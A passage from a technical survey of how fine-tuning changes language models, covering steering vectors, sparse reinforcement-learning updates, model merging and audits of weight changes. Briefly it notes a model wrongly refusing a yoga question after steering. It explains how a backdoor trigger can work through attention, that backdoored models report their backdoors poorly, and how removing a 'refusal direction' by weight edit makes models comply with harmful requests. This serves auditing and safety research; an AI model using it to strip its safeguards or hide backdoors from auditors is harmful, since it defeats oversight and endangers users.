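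For example, suppose a head reads nine ordinary tokens and one trigger token, all with a match score of 0. Each gets a tenth of the attention. If the trigger's value contains 10 units of risk, 1 unit reaches the last token. An added vector then raises the trigger's score to 4 and directly subtracts 3 units of risk. The trigger's share of the attention becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86%.

| Risk at the last token | Without the vector | With the vector |
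|---|---|---|
| Trigger absent | 0 | −3 |
| Trigger present | 1 | 5.6 |

The evidence for this mechanism is preliminary. When the researchers replaced the last token's queries with the base model's in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. This shows that the queries matter, but not that they match the trigger's keys or that the trigger's values point towards risk. Changes to attention patterns seem to matter little for some other steering vectors. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that freezing those patterns weakened vectors that control refusal by only about 9%.

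Models trained with either an adapter or a vector were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a backdoor. In the interim report, accuracy was much lower when the model had to behave normally, rather than cautiously, without the trigger.

### Vectors trained for reasoning

Similar results hold for mathematical reasoning, which might seem harder to add with one vector than a new fact or attitude. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector at the end of each layer, with the original weights frozen. In the formula from Xu and colleagues, each vector changes only the bias. The table shows accuracy after training and testing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

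| Model | Base | Vectors | Rank-4 adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The vectors recovered between 88% and 100% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Adapters closed only part of the remaining gap in the first three models here and did worse than the vectors in the fourth, although Sinii and colleagues write that adapters always close it. An answer counted only if it appeared in a particular format, so part of the rise from 0.6% may come from learning the format rather than from better reasoning.

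*Small Vectors, Big Effects* examines such vectors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors in every layer raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. A single vector at the best layer reached 40.1%. A vector at the last layer alone reached 29.4%, mainly by making the answer more likely to begin with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of that vector's gain.

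The experiment also tracked how a constant vector's effect changes in later layers. One layer later, the shift at each token still had a cosine of at least 0.8 with the average shift. The cosine then fell, but stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the output. A fine-tune that adds exactly one vector can therefore look much less concentrated if an auditor measures activations several layers later.

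### When one vector is not enough

A rank-one weight change adds a single direction at a strength that depends on the input, so it doesn't always reduce to a constant vector. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that rank-one adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full reasoning training in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Steering with the adapters' output directions gave inconclusive results. It had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal size of the activations, and the model's output was then repeatedly interrupted by "Wait". The adapters' usefulness may therefore have depended on when they were active as well as on the directions they added.

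Emergent misalignment also seems harder to capture with an averaged vector. In the single-layer experiment on insecure code described earlier, averaged vectors reproduced only part of the adapters' effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* likewise builds vectors by averaging the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base on the same prompts, then scales them by a chosen strength. Averaging can lose shifts that differ between prompts, and a higher strength may partly compensate.

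*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes a broader but rougher test. The experimenter trained 20 sets of rank-2 adapters, one adapter per layer, to change Qwen1.5-14B's behaviour, without specifying how. Another model then described the changes caused by the adapters and by vectors averaged from them. The descriptions matched well in five of the 20 cases. One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vectors did not. The match scores ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86, so the count of five depends heavily on the cutoff for a good match.

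### One direction in the whole parameter space

Contrastive weight steering looks for a single direction in the weights instead of the activations. It starts with two small fine-tunes of the same model, one on examples of a behaviour and the other on examples of its opposite. The experimenters generate the examples by instructing the model to show or avoid a trait, such as flattering the user, and leave the instruction out during training. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the two sets of fine-tuned weights, the direction is

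w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Adding a positive multiple of w to the model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting one weakens it. Because w is the difference between two fine-tunes, the changes they share cancel out. For example, if one fine-tune moves the weights by 3 units along a format direction and 2 along a trait direction, and the other moves them by 3 and −2, the difference is 0 along the format direction and 4 along the trait direction.

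Although w is a single direction in a space of billions of weights, its effect on the activations depends on the prompt, as with any weight change. A steering vector instead adds the same shift every time. The dependence on the prompt might help weight steering work on unfamiliar prompts, though experiments so far haven't isolated the reason.

In tests of flattery on questions unlike the training examples, weight steering was more effective than activation steering, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. It was also better at reducing flattery in a model that had learned to agree with users because the users in its training data were always right. When the aim was to make the model unethical, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to direct multiple-choice answers. When the model reasoned first, activation steering more often produced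 answers that contradicted the reasoning.

These comparisons mostly used one kind of activation steering, so a better version might narrow the gap. They also tested for side effects only with multiple-choice questions. In another test, the goal was to make a model refuse harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, which it had learned never to refuse. Weight steering worked, but activation steering did not. Mixing examples of refusal into the training data also worked surprisingly well.

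The weight direction can also help check other fine-tuned models without running them on prompts. The experimenters built an "evil" weight direction and computed its cosine similarity with the weight differences of models trained on harmful or harmless data. With a few exceptions, the cosine similarity distinguished the models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment from the others.

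## Reinforcement learning that changes few weights in every layer

Reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning often leaves most individual weights unchanged, but the weights it does change are spread across almost every matrix and give updates of nearly full rank. Rounding accounts for part of this pattern. A rank-one adapter, by contrast, usually changes every entry of a matrix but can change the matrix's output in only one direction. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to which layers control the new behaviour.

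### Sparse updates of nearly full rank

In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models with their versions from just before reinforcement learning. The models were trained with seven algorithms, some of which learn from ready-made pairs of better and worse answers. This training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

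The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly all matrices. Only the normalisation layers hardly changed. In the four models whose updates were checked for rank, the average rank of the updates was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

Like the identity update in the four-by-four example, a sparse update can easily have high rank. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, changing 0.024% of the weights can be enough for a full-rank update. If 20% of the weights change in no particular pattern, we should expect nearly full rank. The rank therefore adds little information here, beyond ruling out that the update is equivalent to a small, low-rank adapter.

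The source of the training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the model itself, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing two common constraints that keep a model near its starting point, a penalty on drifting away and a cap on gradient size, made almost no difference (68.8% of weights unchanged instead of 69.8%).

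### Training only the changed weights

To test whether the unchanged weights matter, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model fully and recorded which weights had changed. They then retrained it from the same starting point, with the same data and settings, but set the gradients of the weights that had not changed to zero. They did this with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, and with PRIME, a quite different algorithm that rewards reasoning steps in answers the model generates during training.

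The restricted models did at least as well as the full ones. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3% for the full model. With PRIME, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the full model. The restricted models' weights also ended up close to those of the full models. Within a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and within 10⁻⁴ all of them did.

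Weights outside the trained set match automatically. If they make up 80% of the total, an overall match of 94% means that about 70% of the trained weights matched. The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is also very loose for changes this small. The original model might match the fine-tuned one almost as well at that tolerance, but the paper's comparison of tolerances stops at 10⁻⁵.

The test scores are better evidence, because they show that the model could learn the task with the other weights frozen. However, the choice of weights came from a finished training run, and a different choice might have worked too. A large minority of the changed weights depends on the random seed. Two DPO runs that differed only in seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

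### What counts as unchanged

The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.00002. Near 0.001, they are about 0.000008 apart, so the same change alters the stored weight.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by at most 10⁻⁵, so their count misses some changes in the stored values. For example, a weight near 0.001 can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged, because that step is smaller than the tolerance. Their appendix repeats the count with tolerances down to 10⁻⁸. Two later papers allow a comparison of counting methods on the same models. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, while *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues,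 2025) used a test equivalent to checking whether the stored values are identical.

| Model | Unchanged within 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged on the strict count | Source of strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B (PPO) | 80.8% | 52.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMath-7B (GRPO) | 68.5% | 68.1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
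| DeepScaleR-1.5B (GRPO) | 77.4% | 53.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepCoder-1.5B (GRPO) | 70.3% | 45.5% | Zhu and colleagues |

The names in brackets are training algorithms. The choice of tolerance changes the share of weights counted as unchanged by more than 20 percentage points for four of the five models. Even on the strict count, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%). The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from a small model with unusually long training.

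A strict count removes the effect of the tolerance but not of rounding. To test for rounding, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger and so more likely to reach the next stored value. Most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work in which storing the weights as 32-bit numbers had the same effect without improving the model's performance. Many of the "unchanged" weights had therefore received updates too small for the format to record.

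Whether this rounding matters depends on why the changed weights are being counted. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) count them to reduce the data that machines exchange during training. They round the weights to bfloat16 before comparing them, because the model uses the rounded values in its next computation, and they find that more than 98% of the weights stay the same over intervals of up to eight steps. If a model runs in bfloat16, an update lost to rounding has no effect on its answers, but an unchanged weight still doesn't show that training computed no update for it.

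Rounding can also raise the rank of an update. Suppose training computes a rank-one update with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.6), in units of the gap between adjacent stored values. After rounding, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 2), so one of the four weights is unchanged and the rank is two. This may help explain how updates can have nearly full rank even though, according to a report that Zhu and colleagues cite, even rank-one adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

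### Is there a pattern beyond rounding?

Zhu and colleagues think that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but doesn't cause it. They think the base model's structure steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights, and rounding then hides the smaller updates elsewhere. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changed weights tended to be small and tended not to be "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix.

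Rounding alone could produce some of this. Adding 0.00002 to every weight would change the stored values of weights near 0.001 but not of those near 0.01. Runs from the same base model would then change many of the same weights, simply because those weights start out small.

They also rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance, which they interpret as evidence that the model's structure determines where updates go. But a rotation changes which entries are small, and a reordering moves the entries to new positions, so the overlap would also fall if rounding were the explanation.

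Their training experiment gives stronger support. They froze different sets of weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured how its answers diverged from the original model's. Training only the small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, followed full training closely and reached similar accuracy. Training only the principal half gave the worst result, so the number of trainable weights can't be the whole explanation. But rounding also cancels more of the updates to large weights, so repeating the experiment in 32-bit precision would be a cleaner test.

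### The Fisher explanation

In September 2026, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on rounding. The Fisher information of a weight measures how much the probabilities of the model's own answers respond to a small change in that weight. For weight θᵢ it is

Fᵢ = the average of (∂ log π(y|x)/∂θᵢ)²,

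where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the average is over prompts and the model's own answers. They prove that the expected gradient gᵢ for the weight satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ A·√Fᵢ.

In reinforcement learning, A measures how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt. If rewards are either 0 or 1, A is at most 0.5, so a weight with Fᵢ = 10⁻⁶ has an expected gradient of at most 0.0005. In supervised fine-tuning, A measures the mismatch between the training answers and the model's own, and can be very large if the model assigns the training answers low probability. This fits the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning gives sparse updates when the model trains on its own answers.

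To explain why most weights have low Fisher information, Zhang and colleagues use the example of a sentence that begins "She drank a cup of". The likely next words, "tea" and "coffee", have a lot in common. A weight that raises the scores of drinks in general raises both, which hardly changes the choice between them. At each token, the Fisher information is the variance of these score changes, with each word counted in proportion to its probability, so it is low when the scores of the likely words change by similar amounts.

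Suppose "tea" and "coffee" each have a probability of 0.5. If increasing a weight raises both scores at a rate of 1, the variance is 0. If it raises only the score of "tea" at that rate, the variance is 0.25. Words with very low probabilities contribute almost nothing to the variance, however differently their scores respond. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average Fisher information was 16% of what it would have been if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely, and 4% after 1,000 training steps.

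The Fisher information also helps predict which weights are useful for learning. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on mathematics problems, updating only the weights whose Fisher information was initially highest. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did worse. Zhang and colleagues chose these weights before any training, whereas the other test retrained weights that training had already changed.

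The theory gives a less complete explanation of which weights end up unchanged. The bound applies to the expected gradient at one step, but the total change also depends on noise and the optimiser. For example, Adam rescales each entry of the gradient, so a weight with a consistently small gradient can still change a lot.

Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning avoids the weights to which the model is most sensitive. This appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who find the largest gradients at the weights to which the model's answers are most sensitive. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a substitute for sensitivity, which would have taken too much compute to measure directly. A weight can be large in the low-rank approximation without having high Fisher information. Rounding could also explain the difference, since even a large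 gradient may not change the stored value of a large weight.

### Choosing which adapter entries to train

The choice of trainable weights also matters in adapters, though much more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) used adapters of the form B·A, froze A at its random starting values and trained only a small number of entries in B. They chose these entries either at random or by the size of the average gradient over a few examples. The table shows the resulting accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

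| Training and test | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, seven benchmarks | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH-500 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 43.6% | 41.4% |

The supervised runs trained 50,000 entries and the reinforcement-learning runs 10,000, which is about 0.05% of the adapter. Part of the large gain on GSM8K may come from learning the answer format, as with the vectors trained for reasoning.

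Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how gradients add up over training. In supervised fine-tuning, gradients at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.76, so almost any entry was pushed consistently in one direction. In reinforcement learning the average was 0.04, and most of the updates cancelled out. Only entries with a consistent gradient moved far enough to affect the result. Training random entries still worked in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It reached 50.2% on MATH-500, compared with 50.8% for the full adapter and 43.6% before training.

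Most of the selected entries were in the attention value and output matrices and the last matrix of each MLP. With a different random A, the best individual entries changed, but they were still in the same matrices and layers. This makes sense because A determines what input each column of B receives. The behaviour can therefore be located only to particular matrices and layers, since the individual entries have no fixed meaning.

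### Merging two sparse updates

Models trained with reinforcement learning can merge badly, even though their changes should seldom overlap if each training run changes few weights. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of models trained separately from the same base. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on the MATH benchmark after reinforcement learning, but the merged model scored 63.0%, below the base model's 71.5%. By contrast, merging two supervised models that scored 71.5% and 45.5% produced a model that scored 71.9%. The contrast was less clear at 1.5 billion parameters, where a merged supervised model also scored below its parents' average on MATH.

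In the reinforcement-learning pairs that Wu and colleagues examined layer by layer, the two updates were nearly at right angles. Averaging them leaves each at half strength, which could explain why a merged model loses much of what its parents learned. The halving doesn't explain a score below the base model's, because half of each update should still have helped if their effects simply added together. The updates must therefore interact in the model's computation.

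Opposing changes to the same weights don't seem to be the main problem with merging. In the first pair, 11.5% of the weights changed in both runs, and about half of those changes had opposite signs, as expected from unrelated updates. In a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models for mathematics and coding, only about a tenth of the shared changes had opposite signs. Yet the merged model scored 15.2% on a coding test, while the two models it was made from scored 32.9% and 36.6%.

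Wu and colleagues also looked at activations from one layer on school mathematics problems. The merged supervised model's activations lay in a well-populated region between those of the models it was made from, but the merged reinforcement-learning model's activations lay outside any well-populated region. This suggests that the reinforcement-learning updates conflict in the activations even when they rarely conflict in the weights. The evidence is weak, though, because the analysis reduced the activations to two dimensions, which contained only about two thirds of their variation.

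### Swapping layers between two coding models

Not all models trained by reinforcement learning merge badly. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained several versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model from the same starting point on the same problems, but used different tests to decide the reward. A loose reward required a program to pass only tests with small inputs, so a correct but slow program could succeed, while a strict reward required it to pass all the tests.

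On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers. In one comparison, 17.3% of programs ran out of time or memory with a loose reward and 8.7% with the strict one. When Zheng and colleagues set the weights partway between those of a loosely and a strictly trained model, the mix of failures changed smoothly and the share of solved problems hardly changed. The failures in the earlier merging experiment may therefore come from differences in the models' data and training methods rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

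Zheng and colleagues then examined the weight difference between the two fine-tuned models, loose and strict, rather than between either model and its base. The difference was spread out both across layers and within them. The model has 64 layers, so an even spread would put 1.56% of the squared weight difference in each, and layers 2 to 63 were all close to this figure. Within each layer, the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared difference.

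To find out which layers affected behaviour, they built hybrid models with some layers from the loose model and the rest from the strict one. Each hybrid still solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems, so the swaps did not break the model.

| Layers swapped | Share of all layers | Share of the behavioural shift |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 (0–15) | 25% | almost none |
| Middle 32 (16–47) | 50% | all |
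| Eight of the middle layers (24–31) | 12.5% | about half |
| Last 16 (48–63) | 25% | almost none |

The outer half of the network contained nearly half of the weight difference but had almost no influence on the trade-off between slow and wrong programs. Layers 24 to 31 had about four times as much influence as their share of the weight difference would suggest. A map of weight changes would not have revealed this, because it doesn't show how later layers use each change.

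The swap localises the behaviour only to half of the network, which is still a large region. It also tests only behaviour that differs between the two models, so the outer layers might still be essential for coding skills that both models learned.

A high-rank change can also be simple to control. The weight difference between the loose model and the strict one involved many directions in every layer, but Zheng and colleagues could adjust the behaviour with one number, the multiple of that difference added to the loose model. A multiple of one gives the strict model, and at higher multiples even fewer programs ran out of time or memory. At a multiple of two, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's, on problems that both models solved.

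### Ranking channels by weights and by activations

Large weight changes and large activation changes also tend to occur in different places. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a general assistant with a mathematics model, both relatives of Qwen2.5-7B. The two models differ in more than one stage of training, so the comparison isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

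They ranked the models' output channels in two ways. A channel is one coordinate of a matrix's output and depends on one row of the matrix. The first ranking used the size of the weight difference in that row, and the second used the average absolute difference in the channel's activation while both models read the same answers. The top 1% of each ranking contained 17,505 channels. For English mathematics, 816 channels (4.7%) were in both lists. Across four combinations of language and subject, the overlap was 3.8% to 5.6%, compared with 1% expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but about 95% of the channels in either list are absent from the other.

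The weight and activation rankings can differ partly because the effect of a weight difference depends on the input. For the input (50, 0), a row difference of (0.1, 0) changes the output by 5, while a much larger row difference of (0, 3) has no effect. The activation ranking also includes changes inherited from earlier layers, which the weight ranking does not. Finally, some channels have much larger activations than others, so they tend to rank higher by absolute difference.

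The activation ranking also depends heavily on the test text. The top channels for English mathematics and English science had 67.6% in common, but those for English and Arabic mathematics had only 25.3%, so language affected the ranking more than subject did. Jin and colleagues used the ranking to choose which rows to copy from one model to another, and they report that this recovered lost abilities. However, they then briefly fine-tuned all the weights, so the recovery doesn't show that copying the rows was enough by itself.

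An auditor can compare the stored weights exactly to find which entries of a released model differ from the base. This does not show how strongly training pushed on the unchanged entries, or which entries matter. The singular values of the difference show whether a few directions dominate it, which its rank alone does not show. Activation differences show where the effects appear on the chosen text, but the weight changes that cause them may be several layers earlier. Layer swaps and restricted training can connect weights to behaviour, but only for the blocks and behaviour tested. They can also miss other weights through which a model might learn the same behaviour.

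## Refusal removed by a weight edit and restored by later training

In 2024, researchers found a direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether the models refuse harmful requests. They removed it by editing the weights directly, without training. In August 2026, another group further trained models that had been edited this way. One kind of training largely restored refusal but left the edit almost intact.

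### The refusal direction

Chat models learn during fine-tuning to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied this in 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a refusal direction. Projecting this direction out of the residual stream stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

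Arditi and colleagues note that the direction may represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself, and they call their result an existence proof.

Refusal also involves other directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions all affected refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of underspecified requests, and found them geometrically distinct.

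The concentration of refusal in one direction may come from repetitive training data, in which many refusals begin with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures concentration by the stable rank, a matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value. For the matrix of first words that the model is trained to produce, the stable rank is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first word, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 4 if four first words are equally common. In a 1-billion-parameter model, when refusal openings were more varied, activation changes were less concentrated and refusal was harder to remove along one direction.

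Two other results suggest that the training determines how refusal works. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three models on longer refusals that include reasons. Removing the refusal direction then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that training the same base model with three methods produced different refusal directions.

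### From a projection to a weight edit

Let u be the refusal direction, with length 1, and let W be a matrix that takes an input t and adds W·t to the residual stream x. Projecting u out of the result gives

(x + W·t) − u·uᵀ·(x + W·t) = (x − u·uᵀ·x) + (W − u·uᵀ·W)·t.

If nothing earlier in the network has written along u, then uᵀ·x = 0 and the first bracket is x. The projection then has the same effect as replacing W with W − u·uᵀ·W. The same argument applies to each matrix in turn, starting with the embedding matrix, which writes the first vector at each token.

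The equivalence holds only if the edit covers every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream. In the July experiment, the failed edit against the misaligned persona covered only six matrices.

The weight difference in each matrix is

ΔW = −u·(Wᵀ·u)ᵀ.

This is a rank-one change. Its output direction is u for every matrix, but its input direction, Wᵀ·u, differs from matrix to matrix. In the four-by-four example, if W is the identity and u is f₁, every entry of ΔW is −0.25, so ΔW is update 1 multiplied by −½.

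The edit therefore removes one direction from the activations but, like most rank-one changes, alters nearly every entry of the matrices it modifies in every layer. The change is also probably small in norm, because it removes only one of thousands of output directions. On tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, the largest edited model in each of five families scored within 1.5 points of the original. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

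The edit is spread over layers because the researchers built it that way. Arditi later said that they removed the direction everywhere for simplicity, not out of necessity. A map of the changed weights would therefore show where the researchers intervened rather than where the model computes refusal.

### Fine-tuning the edited models

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made such edits in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They removed the refusal direction completely from three Llama models. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they reduced it by an amount that varied from layer to layer. They then trained all the weights of each edited model in two separate ways, neither of which aimed to undo the edit:

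- Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. About 0.1% of it consists of refusals, or roughly 260 examples.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used prompts from a dialogue dataset and a separate reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

To measure the refusal rate R, they gave each model 100 harmful prompts and had another language model label the answers as refusal or compliance. Behavioural preservation is the share of the edit's effect that remains after training:

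P = (R_base − R_trained) / (R_base − R_edited).

R_base is the refusal rate before the edit. P is 1 if training leaves the edit's effect unchanged and 0 if training restores the original rate. For the smallest Llama model after supervised fine-tuning, P is (0.97 − 0.63)/(0.97 − 0.08), or 0.38.

| Model | Before edit | After edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | P, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
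| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, while RLHF removed only 2%. The two methods used different data, and the learning rate was ten times higher in the supervised runs, so this gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally removes less of such edits' effect. RLHF also had few refusals to reward, since the edited models refused only 6% of harmful requests on average.

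The edit lost most of its effect in Qwen and SOLAR, the two models where it was only partial. A partial edit may be easier to undo, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

Glass and colleagues also gave the unedited models the same supervised fine-tuning, and their mean refusal rate rose from 0.90 to 0.94. They take this small rise as evidence that the fine-tuning reversed the edit's effect in the edited models, rather than making any model refuse more. But four of the five unedited models already refused almost everything, so their rates could hardly rise. The fifth, SOLAR, went from 0.60 to 0.79, so the training data may teach some refusal by itself. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned to refuse would help separate new learning from the return of an old ability.

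The control also changes how we interpret SOLAR's result. SOLAR's P of −0.04 suggests that the edit's effect had disappeared, but P becomes 0.23 if we replace the original rate of 0.60 with 0.79, the rate the unedited model reached after the same training.

### How much of the edit remained

The length of uᵀ·W measures how strongly a matrix can write along the refusal direction. The vector recovery ratio compares this length at three stages:

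ρ = (‖uᵀ·W_trained‖ − ‖uᵀ·W_edited‖) / (‖uᵀ·W_base‖ − ‖uᵀ·W_edited‖).

A ρ of 0 means the matrix writes as weakly along u as it did just after the edit, and a ρ of 1 means it has regained its original strength. For the refusal edit, ρ averaged 0.010 after supervised fine-tuning and never exceeded 0.019. After RLHF it averaged 0.005.

Even 1% may overstate how much of the edit training reversed, because ρ compares only lengths. Suppose uᵀ·W is (10, 0) before the edit, (0, 0) after it and (0, 0.2) after further training. Then ρ is 0.02, although training has restored none of the original. Glass and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the training update points exactly opposite to the edit, which is zero in this example. They found that training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run and 0.09% on average.

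Relative to the original weights, training changed the matrices 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random directions. In the models with complete removal, the new values of uᵀ·W had a cosine of 0.071 with the original ones. The matrices had begun to write along u again, but weakly and in response to mostly different inputs.

Across 20 runs, covering both kinds of training and a second edit described below, the correlation between ρ and the share of the behavioural effect lost was weak (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). Twenty runs can't rule out a moderate relationship, since the 95% interval for r extends from about −0.24 to 0.61. The sizes are more convincing than the correlation. In SOLAR, refusal returned to its original rate while training reversed less than 1% of the edit. (That was also the largest reversal in any run, so the two may not be wholly unrelated.)

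An auditor who finds the edit intact in a model's weights therefore still has to test whether the model refuses. The same applies to an edit meant to make a model safer, and Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

### An edit for shorter answers

The second edit strengthened a direction for brevity by replacing W with W + a·u·uᵀ·W, where u is now the brevity direction and a sets the strength in each layer. The change to each matrix is again rank one. Glass and colleagues measured the average length of answers to 300 prompts that asked for a very brief summary.

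| Mean answer length | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Before edit | 107.8 |
| After edit | 60.7 |
| After edit and supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 |
| After edit and RLHF | 59.4 |
| After RLHF without the edit | 95.9 |

Average preservation was 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.03 after RLHF. The weights changed even less along the brevity direction than along the refusal direction, with an average ρ of 0.0004 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.0001 after RLHF.

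Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data. OpenOrca contains refusals, which directly oppose the refusal edit, but few examples that oppose short answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the brevity results varied widely between models. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models gave answers as short as before or shorter, while SOLAR's answers went from 72 tokens back to 128, slightly above their original length. Varying the number of refusals in the training data would test the explanation more directly, but the experiment used a single mixture for each kind of training.

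### How refusal might return

Glass and colleagues did not trace how refusal returned. They suggest that the models refuse through other pathways after fine-tuning and that the original direction no longer controls refusal. They did not test this by projecting the direction out again after fine-tuning.

Their weight measurements also don't rule out refusal returning along the original direction. In the earlier example, suppose the input to the matrix is (0.1, 5). Before the edit, the matrix writes 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit along u. After the edit and further training, it writes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit. The activation along u is back to its old value, even though ρ is only 0.02 and training has reversed none of the edit. Nobody has checked whether the real inputs behave like this. The measurements covered only the attention output matrices and the last matrix of each MLP, so they would miss changes in the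 matrices that read from the residual stream.

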